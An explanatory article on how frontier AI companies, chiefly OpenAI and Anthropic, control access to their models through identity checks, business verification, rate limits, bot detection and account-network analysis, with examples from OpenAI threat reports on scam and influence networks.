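# Identity Checks, Bot Detection and Abuse Prevention at Frontier AI Companies

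## What are access controls at an AI company, and what were they before 2025?

An access control is any rule or mechanism that determines who may use an AI company's models, which models they may use, and how much. Examples include passwords, lists of countries where a service is available, caps on messages per hour, and passport checks before a user can access the newest model. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), can impose such rules because they keep those models on servers they control. Users send requests to the servers and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model.

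Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They give up most of this power by doing so, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot see who is running it or take it back.

### Three routes to a model

Most people use a consumer app, meaning a website or phone program such as ChatGPT, and deal with the company directly. The company holds their sign-up details (usually an email address or phone number), their conversations, and a payment record if they subscribe.

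Businesses and programmers more often use the API, the interface through which their own software sends requests to a model. They pay for access and build products on it, which OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) expressly allow. The AI company knows the business and can monitor its requests, but normally doesn't know who uses the business's product. A homework-help app with 100,000 pupils may look to the AI company like a single customer with a lot of traffic.

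The remaining route is through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing power and also sells access to models. The customer signs a contract with the cloud company and pays it, and the cloud company knows the customer best. How much the model's developer learns about the customer depends on the agreement between the two companies.

These differences limit every control, because a company can only act on information it has. For example, a passport check on an API customer identifies whoever runs the homework helper, but not the pupils who use it.

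### Authentication, identity verification and authorization

Definitions in the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help distinguish three checks that people often confuse in everyday speech. Suppose a developer called Ana writes software that looks for security holes, and wants to use a model that its maker restricts because it is good at hacking. She opens an account with an email address and a password. When she signs in the next morning, the company checks the password. This check is called authentication. Ana proves that she controls something tied to the account, and therefore that she is the account holder. The company still doesn't know who the account holder is, because she could have registered under any name.

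Ana then asks for the restricted model, and the company asks her for a photograph of her passport and a selfie. This is identity verification, which establishes the real person or organization behind an account. (NIST calls the whole process "identity proofing".) The company then decides whether to give Ana the model, and it can refuse even if her passport is genuine. This decision is called authorization. NIST describes it as typically automated, with software evaluating a person's attributes, which in Ana's case might include her employer, her country and her stated purpose.

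Each check can fail or be missing independently of the others. A thief who has Ana's password passes authentication, and the company then treats the thief as the person whose passport it checked. A company can also authorize people it has neither authenticated nor identified, as OpenAI did when it let anyone use ChatGPT without an account. Phone checks fit none of the definitions well. A code sent by text message shows that Ana controls a phone number, and collecting numbers takes money and effort, but the company does not learn her name.

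### Where a control can act

The earliest point is sign-up. OpenAI applies its list of supported countries there and again when a customer creates an API key, the secret code that software uses to identify itself, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*. Phone checks also happen at this stage. In late 2026 OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* listed landlines and internet-based (VoIP) numbers as unacceptable, on the ground that fraud and abuse are more common with them. Under OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, a person who has verified three accounts with one number cannot open a fourth with it. Because phone companies reissue old numbers, a new owner may get the error "Too many signups with this number" because of accounts that a stranger opened. OpenAI offered such people no workaround beyond contacting support or waiting for a fix.

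Payment gives a company a second chance to check users, since a card costs something to obtain and leaves a record. Free services don't have this check. Android Authority's *Why does ChatGPT ask for a phone number?* (2023) listed the lack of a credit card requirement as a reason ChatGPT attracted spammers. Checks at sign-in, such as passwords and passkeys (cryptographic keys stored on the user's device), mainly protect account holders from thieves and don't stop an account holder who means harm.

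Once a customer has access, the company can examine each request and refuse to answer it, or slow down a customer who sends too many. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts such blocking safeguards alongside monitoring, which matters because some abuse only shows up as a pattern over time. A single request to draft a social media post looks ordinary, but in August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that an investigation of such posts had led it to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in Russia. The accounts were all promoting the same self-described expert community, and OpenAI banned them.

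Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users can appeal if they think the company has enforced a rule against them by mistake.

At sign-up, a company can stop an abuser before any harm happens, but it knows almost nothing about the person and will turn away some honest people. It knows much more later, but some of the harm may already have happened. Between 2020 and 2024, OpenAI, whose practice is the best documented publicly, moved much of its checking from the early points in this sequence to the later ones.

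### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, its new language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The company called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work. In May it adopted a policy it called staged release. It would publish the models from smallest to largest, allowing time after each release to see how people used them, and would share the larger ones early with partners in AI and security. Six months after the first release, OpenAI noted that the AI company Hugging Face had also decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and that a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI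 had held back the large versions of a similar model, GROVER.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November. Partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size seemed to add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but the developer of a downloadable model can see very little of how people use it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

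Staged release lets a company control when people get a model, but not what they do with it afterwards. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most organizations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access. Developers joined a waiting list, and those who got in had to pass a production review before their application could go live. OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developers planned to deal with misuse. None of the published questions required proof of the applicant's identity. OpenAI was vetting uses, and it was still adding detail to its rules in early 2021. According to the changelog of its usage policies, it clarified in February that tweet and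 Instagram generators were not allowed, and added detailed case-by-case requirements in March.

OpenAI ended its waiting list for GPT-3 on November 18, 2021. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free content filter. It still reviewed applications before launch and limited access by country. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) listed Cuba, Iran and Russia among the excluded countries. OpenAI had not explained how it chose them. James Kobielus, an analyst at the consultancy TDWI, broadly approved of the release but wondered what the criteria for the country list were and who decided to add or remove a country.

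### Structured access

Two months later, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this way of offering a model and set out a theory of it. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, used "structured access" for an arrangement in which the developer controls how users interact with an AI system. The controls should stop users from doing harm with the system and from escaping the limits by modifying or copying it. Shevlane starts from the idea that software is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets its holder into some rooms of a building.

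The alternative was to publish some information about a model and withhold the rest. Shevlane argues that partial publication cannot give users enough information for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could not use the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Published information also cannot be recalled, and its recipients can pass it on. For these reasons, Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access.

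Some of the controls he describes change the model itself, and others govern how people use it. A developer who wants nobody to use a model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Developers can also set different tiers of access for different kinds of user and limit the number of queries. Query limits also make it harder to train a rival model on the first one's answers. Several of these ideas became standard practice only after 2025, most visibly in trusted access programs, which give vetted users capabilities that others do not get.

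Critics could object that this gives power to AI companies, which have products to sell. Shevlane answers that handing out copies of a technology lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it. A shared say requires governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. Shevlane also argues that wide availability doesn't necessarily make power more equal. If anyone could buy handcuffs, they would still mostly serve the police, who have the legal right to arrest people. These points seem right, but they don't make a company's own decisions any more accountable in the meantime. Kobielus's question about the country list illustrates this problem.

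### Looser checks, 2022 to 2024

Meanwhile, OpenAI was removing its review procedures for developers. From October 25, 2022, they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application for review, and from November 9 they no longer had to register applications at all. OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring for violations, according to its policy changelog. A post on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's reasoning that the change would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". Three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot that its early rules had discouraged developers from building. Access to its image generator DALL·E 2 also expanded quickly, from 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in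 March to more than 1.5 million users in September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

In August 2023, opening a ChatGPT account still required a phone number. Android Authority explained this as a way to keep out bots and stop people from using extra accounts to get around usage limits. OpenAI later dropped the requirement for ordinary ChatGPT accounts but kept it for a customer's first API key.

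On April 1, 2024, OpenAI began to let people use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) explained that the company already had more than 100 million weekly users and wanted to reach people who were curious but unwilling to sign up. Because OpenAI knew less about anonymous visitors, it gave them a more restricted service. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT for access without an account* (2024) reported that OpenAI blocked a wider range of topics for them and limited them to the older GPT-3.5, while the stronger GPT-4 required a paid subscription. Tech.co noted that Claude and Gemini still required an account at the time.

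The best evidence from the time on whether the later, looser controls worked is a case that OpenAI described to a US government agency in March 2024. Working with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. OpenAI (2024) argued that it could not have done this if the models' weights had been published, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The argument is sound, though it comes from a company that sells access. The case also shows the limit of checking late, since the hackers were already using the models when OpenAI found them.

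### Later steps, 2025 to 2026

All but one of the steps below are OpenAI's.

- **April 2025:** OpenAI plans to require a government-issued ID from organizations that want certain future models through the API, as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI adopts one set of usage policies for all its products.
- **June 2026:** An export-control order adds a government's rules to the companies' own on who may have access.
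- **August 25, 2026:** OpenAI reports its ban on the Russian account cluster.
- **September 1, 2026:** OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, which calls for stronger safeguards, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
- **September 3, 2026:** OpenAI announces Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, one of the entries in OpenAI's *Security* news index.
- **September 30, 2026:** OpenAI reports that it has disrupted a coordinated campaign of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.
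- **October 21, 2026:** OpenAI publishes clearer limits on using its models and their outputs to train competing ones.
- **Late 2026:** OpenAI may ask for a phone check from people who open Codex, its coding tool, in the ChatGPT desktop app.
- **November 20, 2026:** Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need its prior approval, a change listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

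## How does an identity check work, and who has to pass one?

OpenAI began asking some of its API customers for identity documents in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some Claude users a year later. Both outsource the checks to Persona Identities, a San Francisco firm that also provides age checks for ChatGPT and the games platform Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Persona collects a photograph of the document and often a selfie, checks them, and sends the AI company the result.

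### From the prompt to the decision

A check often starts when a user requests a particular product, as when Ana, the developer, applies for a restricted model. In other cases, it starts because the company has noticed something about the account, such as signs of fraud. The user sees a prompt or receives a notice, and follows a link to Persona's forms. According to *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a guide by the software firm ax Inc., customers of OpenAI's API have to add a payment method first, so OpenAI already has their billing details when it asks for a passport.

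The user then photographs the document. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the physical original, not a photocopy, screenshot or scan. A copy hides much of the evidence of whether a document is genuine, such as the way a hologram catches the light or the edge of a pasted-in portrait. Both companies also refuse mobile driver's licenses. These carry a digital signature from the issuing authority, but software can check it only if it receives the data directly from the phone, because a photograph of the screen doesn't contain the signature.

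Next, software reads the text on the document and looks for signs of forgery. The two companies' help pages don't list Persona's tests, but identity-checking firms commonly compare the layout and typefaces with genuine documents of the same kind, look for traces of editing, and test whether the printed details match the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport. Those lines include check digits, which are calculated from the other data by a fixed rule. For a date of birth, the software multiplies the six digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results, and keeps the last digit. A passport writes April 12, 1985 as 850412, which gives 56 + 15 + 0 + 28 + 3 + 2 = 104, so the check digit is 4. If a forger changes the year to 1995, the total becomes 111 and the check digit should be 1. The rule is public, so this test only catches forgers who neglect to update the check digit.

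A stolen passport would pass all of these tests, which is why the vendor may also ask for a selfie. Before comparing faces, the vendor runs a liveness check to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that in June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of a request in ChatGPT for a live video of the user turning their head and blinking. A printed photograph can't blink, and a flat picture looks wrong when it turns. Fake video is harder to catch, particularly if an attacker feeds it to the software in place of the camera's picture. Programs that do this with webcams are easy to find. That may be why Anthropic, which accepted webcams in spring 2026, mentioned only phones on its help page by early November, although it gave no reason for the change.

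In the last test, software turns the selfie into a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the face, and matches it against the photo on the document. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes this step for Claude. The vendor accepts the match if its score is above some threshold. A higher threshold rejects more impostors, but also more honest people whose passport photos are old.

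A user can fail an identity check for reasons other than forgery. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists blurry or expired documents, details that don't match the account, and technical faults. An organization can also fail because it "does not meet current eligibility requirements", which the page doesn't define. Passing doesn't guarantee access, because OpenAI treats verification as one part of eligibility and some of its products also require a separate review. In NIST's terms, Ana has completed identity proofing but is still waiting for authorization.

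### What Persona keeps and what the AI company sees

According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can open the records through Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is also the "data controller", the legal term for the party that decides why and how personal data is used, so it sets how long the data is kept. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* pointed out that the help page doesn't specify that period.

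Anthropic promises in every version of the page not to train its models on identity data or share it for marketing. In the spring, it also said that Persona would delete the data in line with Anthropic's limits and the law, and that Persona could use the data to improve its fraud prevention. By early November, Anthropic had removed both statements. The newer text allows "fraud prevention partners" to use the data for verification and fraud prevention, but names only Persona.

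The privacy policy for Claude's consumer plans is more specific about what the data includes. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policies, captured a new version on July 9, the day after it took effect, and noted a further change in September. The July version adds a category called "Verification Data", which covers the image of the document, the details on it (such as the ID number and date of birth), photos or video of the user, facial geometry templates, and the result of the check. The policy treats all of this as data that Anthropic collects, even though Persona holds the images, because Persona acts on Anthropic's behalf.

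OpenAI has published less. In ChatGPT age checks, it learns only that the user is an adult, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). Its help page on organization verification doesn't explain who keeps the documents or for how long. But to enforce its limit on how many organizations a person can verify, OpenAI or Persona must keep something that identifies the person or the document. A user in the forum thread *Why do I need to verify my ID if I'm already subscribed?* drew the same conclusion from what happened when someone tried to verify a second organization with the same ID.

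### What a passed check proves

A passed check is good evidence that the person holding the phone was the one pictured on a document that looked genuine. It doesn't show who will use the account the next day. Ana could pass and then give her password to a friend, or she could be working for someone who doesn't want to show their own passport. Better forgery tests wouldn't help, because her document would be real and her face would match it.

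People noticed this gap early. In the thread *Unable to reset the verification link* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had apparently used up the one verification that OpenAI allowed per ID. Another user suggested inviting "another willing party". That person might well be a colleague entitled to take part, but the same method would work with a paid stranger.

The check makes abuse more expensive. Someone who wants 50 verified accounts needs about 50 willing people with valid documents, where previously they might have needed only 50 email addresses and some phone numbers. It also gives the company a name to start from when something goes wrong. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, from the research firm Forrester, guesses that OpenAI wanted to be able to connect real people to harmful requests that had slipped past its safeguards. If Ana rents out her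 account and the renter misuses it, OpenAI can at least find Ana. This should deter people with something to lose, but it will do little to deter someone who lends their face for a small fee and expects never to hear about it again.

### OpenAI's Verified Organization rule

In OpenAI's API, an "organization" is the account that holds the API keys and is billed. It may belong to a large company or a single hobbyist. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a Verified Organization status, which it said would give developers access to its most advanced models. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that someone in the organization had to show a government-issued ID, and that OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said that not every organization would be eligible and that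 some models might later become available without verification.

OpenAI said it introduced the rule because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies (quoted in Dataconomy, 2025). It said verification would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. OpenAI didn't say how many developers had broken the policies or what they had done. Singh and Dataconomy both suspected that OpenAI also wanted to stop rivals from copying its models.

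The published requirement for OpenAI's Verified Organization status was a valid ID that hadn't recently been used to verify another organization, with no questions about the developer's application. OpenAI's early reviews of GPT-3 developers were almost the reverse, because they vetted uses and not identities.

OpenAI first applied the new check to o3 and o4-mini, models that reason at length before answering. The restrictions depended on the customer's usage tier, a rank from 1 to 5 that rises with spending. According to a user's list in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, unverified organizations in tiers 1 to 3 couldn't use either model. Those in tiers 4 and 5 could use both, but couldn't get summaries of the models' reasoning or stream o3's answers, which means receiving the text as the model produces it. OpenAI soon applied the same check to its image generator, gpt-image-1.

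Later gates followed a similar pattern:

- Some months after the launch, OpenAI's help page listed o3 streaming and the image model as the benefits of verification, as a reply to Denis_Pronto, in *O3 model fails to work and requires verification*, quoted it.
- When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, unverified organizations could use it but not stream it, according to the thread *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*.
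- A paying subscriber met the check when trying to use Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for assembling AI agents.

Putting streaming behind an ID check on safety grounds is odd, because a streamed answer contains the same text as one that arrives all at once, and a malicious user could wait for the full answer. In *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a developer complained that there was "no justification" for treating streaming as riskier. The reason may be that a company can inspect a complete answer before sending it, whereas with streaming the customer has already read the beginning by the time a filter flags the end. The restriction gave developers of chat products a strong commercial incentive to verify, since chatbot users don't like to stare at a blank screen while they wait for an answer.

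OpenAI rewrote the page in about late May 2026. A copy from June 19 was marked as updated 28 days earlier, and the rules were the same in August. They cover "certain products, features, models, or programs" and no longer list which ones. The 90-day period is gone, and an individual can now verify only one account or organization. Someone who attempts more may lose access. This is stricter for consultants who build software for several clients, because they could previously verify a new client's organization every three months. One forum user already considered that limit unworkable. Each further client now has to find somebody else to show an ID.

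### Who in ChatGPT has to show an ID?

Most ID requests in ChatGPT that OpenAI has explained concern age, but the company also asks some users for ID for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, as it stood in July 2026, says the company "occasionally" asks users for more information, such as a copy of a government-issued ID, as part of its compliance and security measures, to make sure they are eligible to use its services. The page names no triggers and rules out exceptions. OpenAI hasn't told the public which users get these requests, or how many.

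Wallstreetcn took the screenshot from June 2026 as a sign that identity checks were spreading from flagged users to ordinary ones. Huxiu described the same kind of prompt as part of the age system, which asks adults for proof of age when OpenAI's software has mistaken them for minors. Huxiu's reading is plausible, because OpenAI's page on age prediction says that Persona may ask for a live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. But the screenshot doesn't show what triggered the request.

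### Which Claude users does Anthropic check?

Anthropic's help page on identity verification, published in April 2026, listed three occasions for a check: when a user wants "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. ID Tech Wire complained that the page didn't name any product or feature that would lead to a check.

Anthropic was more specific when journalists asked. In April, a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases in which the company saw signs of fraud or abuse, Biometric Update reported. In June, after publishing the privacy policy that would take effect on July 8, the company said the requirement concerned a "small subset" of users, whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations but not banned. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*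 (2026) described the check as part of an improved appeals process that gave these users an alternative to outright suspension.

These statements are narrower than the written rules. A "routine" integrity check doesn't require suspicion, and a user who asks for a restricted capability may have done nothing wrong. The statements seem to describe whom Anthropic was checking at the time, while the help page and the policy allow it to check many more people. Even a "small" number could be large in absolute terms. Claude had tens of millions of monthly users, according to The Next Web, so one user in a thousand would mean tens of thousands of people. Anthropic has given no number. As of October 30, 2026, it still wasn't applying the checks to every user, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

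Some reports went further than the evidence. Huxiu reported that Claude would probably ask for ID when carrying out complex tasks for a user, and Wallstreetcn attributed to Anthropic a remark that such checks might expand as these tasks grew more complex. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic's own summary, lists multi-step tasks and verification as separate changes. Anthropic says there that the purpose of verification is to keep its services "safe and secure", without mentioning agents.

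The policy also says users verify their identity if they "choose to". PPC Land noted that the policy doesn't explain what happens to those who decline. Someone whose account Anthropic has already flagged may lose it if they don't show a passport.

### Checks on businesses

An ID check on an organization's representative identifies that person, but it doesn't show that the organization exists or that the person is authorized to act for it. Both companies now have a separate check for this, called business verification.

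OpenAI asks for the organization's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if requested, a tax or registration number. It may also want official documents and proof that the person filling in the form is authorized to do so. It may then compare the answers with business registers or tax records and screen the organization for compliance and other risks. OpenAI may also ask applicants to describe their activities or how they intend to use its products, so it has partly brought back the question it dropped in 2022. Some products require a business check, some an identity check and some both. Advertisers, for example, only need to verify the business.

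Anthropic added business checks to its help page between June 21 and August 6, 2026. A user's earlier comparison of the page on Diffchecker, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, shows essentially no difference between those dates except in the wording about appeals. Organizations now need to supply a legal name, an address and a registration number, and their representative should also have a photo ID and a phone ready for a selfie. The July 2026 changes to Anthropic's privacy policy apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and business customers have separate agreements, so the policy is a poor guide to how Anthropic handles this information.

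A match in a business register shows that a company is registered, but not that it does any real business. In many countries, anyone can register a company online for a small fee. This is probably why OpenAI combines the lookup with risk screening, and Anthropic also asks to see a person's face.

### What happens after a failed check?

The two companies accept nearly the same documents but treat failure differently.

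| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents named as acceptable | Passports, driver's licenses, state, provincial and national ID cards, residence permits, employment authorization cards | Passports, driver's licenses, state, provincial and national ID cards |
| Issuing countries | A list of supported countries and territories | "Most countries" |
| Another attempt | Only if the notice or product offers one | Several attempts |
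| Help from staff | No manual override of a result, and no details about a decision | A help form for people who have used up their attempts |
| Access after failing | The customer keeps what they already had | No rule given |

OpenAI used to be even stricter. In *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a late 2025 thread on its developer forum, damiandeforge described a Persona session that timed out before showing a result. OpenAI's support staff suggested generating a new link, but added that if the attempt had counted as a failure, "retries are not supported". The developer later reported that somebody, they didn't know who, had fixed the problem, so the rule may have been more flexible in practice. Another user, ryanlldridge, had submitted a picture of an ID on a screen, not knowing that this would fail. Afterwards the settings page still showed a "Start" button, but it led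 to a message that verification was unavailable to the organization.

The difference matters less than it seems, because failing the two checks has different consequences. A developer who fails OpenAI's organization check can't get access to something new, but everything else keeps working. A Claude user with a flagged account may be trying to keep the account itself, so they need a second attempt more.

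Users can still lose their accounts after passing the check, and Anthropic's help page has a heading for them. In the spring it listed four possible reasons: repeated violations of the usage policy, other breaches of the terms of service, being under 18, and creating the account in an unsupported location. The November version mentions only repeated violations of the usage policy or the terms, as examples among "a variety of reasons", and directs users to an appeal form. By then some people had reported being suspended immediately after they showed Russian passports, although nobody had established that nationality was the cause.

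## How do companies detect bots and networks of fake accounts?

Most people who open an account never have to show a passport. Companies decide which accounts to examine more closely using evidence they can easily collect from everyone, such as the device someone signs up from, how fast requests arrive, and what those requests have in common. This evidence helps with bot detection, which means telling automated sign-ups or use from human ones, and with finding account networks, in which one operator runs many accounts and makes them look unrelated.

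AI companies publish few details of their detection systems, probably because a published rule is easier to get around. But the basic methods are common across the web, and OpenAI's threat reports on banned accounts disclose some of the signals its investigators used.

### At sign-up

The best-known test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. AI models can now solve many of these puzzles, so websites also use browser challenges. The sign-up page sends the visitor's browser a small program to run, and the browser must return the result. The program may check that the browser has the features of a normal one, or give it a short calculation. Ordinary visitors rarely notice, but a crude bot that only submits the form fails because it never runs the program. The calculation also makes bulk sign-ups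 slightly more expensive. If it takes half a second, 100,000 sign-ups need about 14 hours of computing time. That is still cheap, so these challenges mostly filter out careless operators.

Companies can also check contact and payment details. They can see whether an email address comes from a provider of throwaway inboxes, or whether hundreds of recent sign-ups used addresses that follow the same pattern. Phone numbers have reputations too, which is why OpenAI refuses internet-based ones. When a customer pays, the company can check whether the same card is already used for other accounts and whether the card's country matches the other sign-up details.

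Companies can also recognize an operator by the device they use. A website can read dozens of facts about a visitor's browser and hardware, and their combination is called a device fingerprint. Suppose one device in 50 has the same screen size as Ana's, one in 40 has her combination of language and time zone, and one in 100 has her graphics chip. If these traits are independent, one device in 200,000 has all three. On a service with 1.2 billion users, that combination would still match about 6,000 people. Real fingerprints use more traits, but two people with the same popular phone can still be hard to tell apart.

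Network addresses are weaker evidence. They show roughly where a connection comes from and whether that is a home or a data center. But a university or mobile operator may put thousands of people behind one address, and a virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's address with its own. Many honest people use VPNs for privacy.

Around the start of November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts could share a device or a payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Users who exceeded the limit saw the message "Device limit reached". The German IT firm ctsd noted in *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026) that OpenAI had not published the thresholds and that signing out of one account didn't make room for another. It described the targets as people who pool the allowances of several $20 subscriptions. OpenAI does let people use one account on several devices,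 according to its help page on account sharing.

### Once the account is in use

A rate limit caps how much a customer can use a service in a given time. In one common design, each request uses one credit, and credits refill at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the maximum is 60 and the customer gains one credit every second, a customer with all 60 credits can send 60 requests at once, but then only one per second. This allows normal bursts of work but prevents the customer from sending 60 requests every second all day.

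Companies can also measure how much processing each request takes. OpenAI planned to introduce a single allowance in December 2026 for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers to use across ChatGPT, Codex and a tool called Work. The allowance would be measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that harder tasks and more advanced models would use up the allowance faster, while quick "Instant" chats would not count. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of the allowance.

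These limits restrict how much an operator can get out of one account, but they don't identify bots. An operator who wants more has to open more accounts, and each one gives the company another card, device or phone number to compare.

The pattern of use can reveal automation more directly. People pause to read, make typing errors and sleep, whereas a simple script may send a request every 20 seconds for three days. The content of requests can also reveal automation. A thousand requests for a 40-word comment about electricity prices, identical except for the commenter's job and home state, probably came from one template. Software can find such requests even when the wording varies, by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for lists that are close together.

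### Why automation proves little at an AI company

AI companies sell automation, so they can't treat almost every automated customer as a problem, as a concert ticket website can. Ana's software might send 10,000 requests at equal intervals between 2 and 4 a.m., all from a single template, and this would be an ordinary use of the API. Traffic from the homework app's thousands of pupils can look like many strangers sharing a password.

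Activity on consumer accounts is also becoming harder to interpret. An agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user) can click, type and keep working while the user is asleep. The company therefore needs to determine whether the use is permitted, which it can't do with a bot test.

Bot tests also miss abusers who work by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case it calls "Date Bait", in which scammers, very likely in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency to lure Indonesian men. An AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, but workers typed many of the prompts into ChatGPT themselves, often to translate or write messages to victims. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. A test for automation might have flagged the API customer, along with many legitimate chatbots, but would have missed the workers.

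AI companies have one advantage over most websites because they can see what their customers ask for. Some people in the Date Bait network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Operators of a Chinese influence campaign used ChatGPT to polish work reports describing how they kept fake social media accounts active, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

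### How a company links accounts

Suppose an investigator has established that account A is running a scam, and the company's records connect it to four others:

```
A ---- same card ---- B ---- same device ---- C
                      |
                      |  same texts,
                      |  same minutes
                      |
                      D . . same VPN address . . E
```

Accounts A and D have nothing directly in common, but B pays with A's card, and B and D send nearly identical prompts within the same few minutes. Software can follow such links from account to account and group every account it reaches. In graph theory, this group is called a connected component.

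The company has to weigh each link by how rare the shared item is. If the software treated all links equally, the group would include E, whose only connection is a VPN address it shares with D, and every stranger who uses that address. A card that pays for two accounts is strong evidence of a connection, while an address that 20,000 accounts use is almost no evidence. With sensible weights, A, B, C and D form a cluster, and E stays out unless other evidence links it to them.

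Even strong links between accounts don't prove that they are part of the same abuse. A married couple may share a card and a laptop when only one of them is a scammer. The company also needs evidence from how the accounts behave.

If the company finds such evidence, it has good reasons to ban the whole cluster at once. If it bans only A, the operator can immediately continue from B, C and D, and can compare them with A to work out how it was detected. The operator may also have divided the work so that no single account looks very suspicious.

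### Malware, scams and propaganda

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a network whose operators wrote mostly in Korean. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow windows of time, and each seemed to have its own job. For example, one might convert Chrome extensions for Apple's Safari, and another might configure VPN servers. A programmer could have an innocent reason to ask for either, but across the cluster OpenAI also found draft phishing emails about cryptocurrency and work on extracting saved passwords from browsers.

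The timing of the activity matched East Asian time zones, and the activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions described in a report by the security firm Trellix. OpenAI disabled all the accounts. It couldn't independently confirm that the operators were North Korean, and it found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report.

Sometimes the first clue comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation prompted by a lead from WhatsApp. The network was probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Across these different stories, the accounts used shared methods, including invented personas and images of forged documents such as passports. OpenAI banned the network and took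 unspecified steps to make it harder for the operators to return.

Some users in the Poipet network kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI concluded that the people who carry out scams can themselves be victims of exploitation. This is another limit on identity checks, which might identify a trafficked worker but not the people who profit.

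Content can link accounts that share no location, including those used in influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, users in countries including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay generated comments in Argentinian Spanish. Many of the comments defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The users' comments appeared on the same Facebook pages and under the same articles, and a Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be for a colleague in Pakistan. Matching network addresses would probably not have connected these users.

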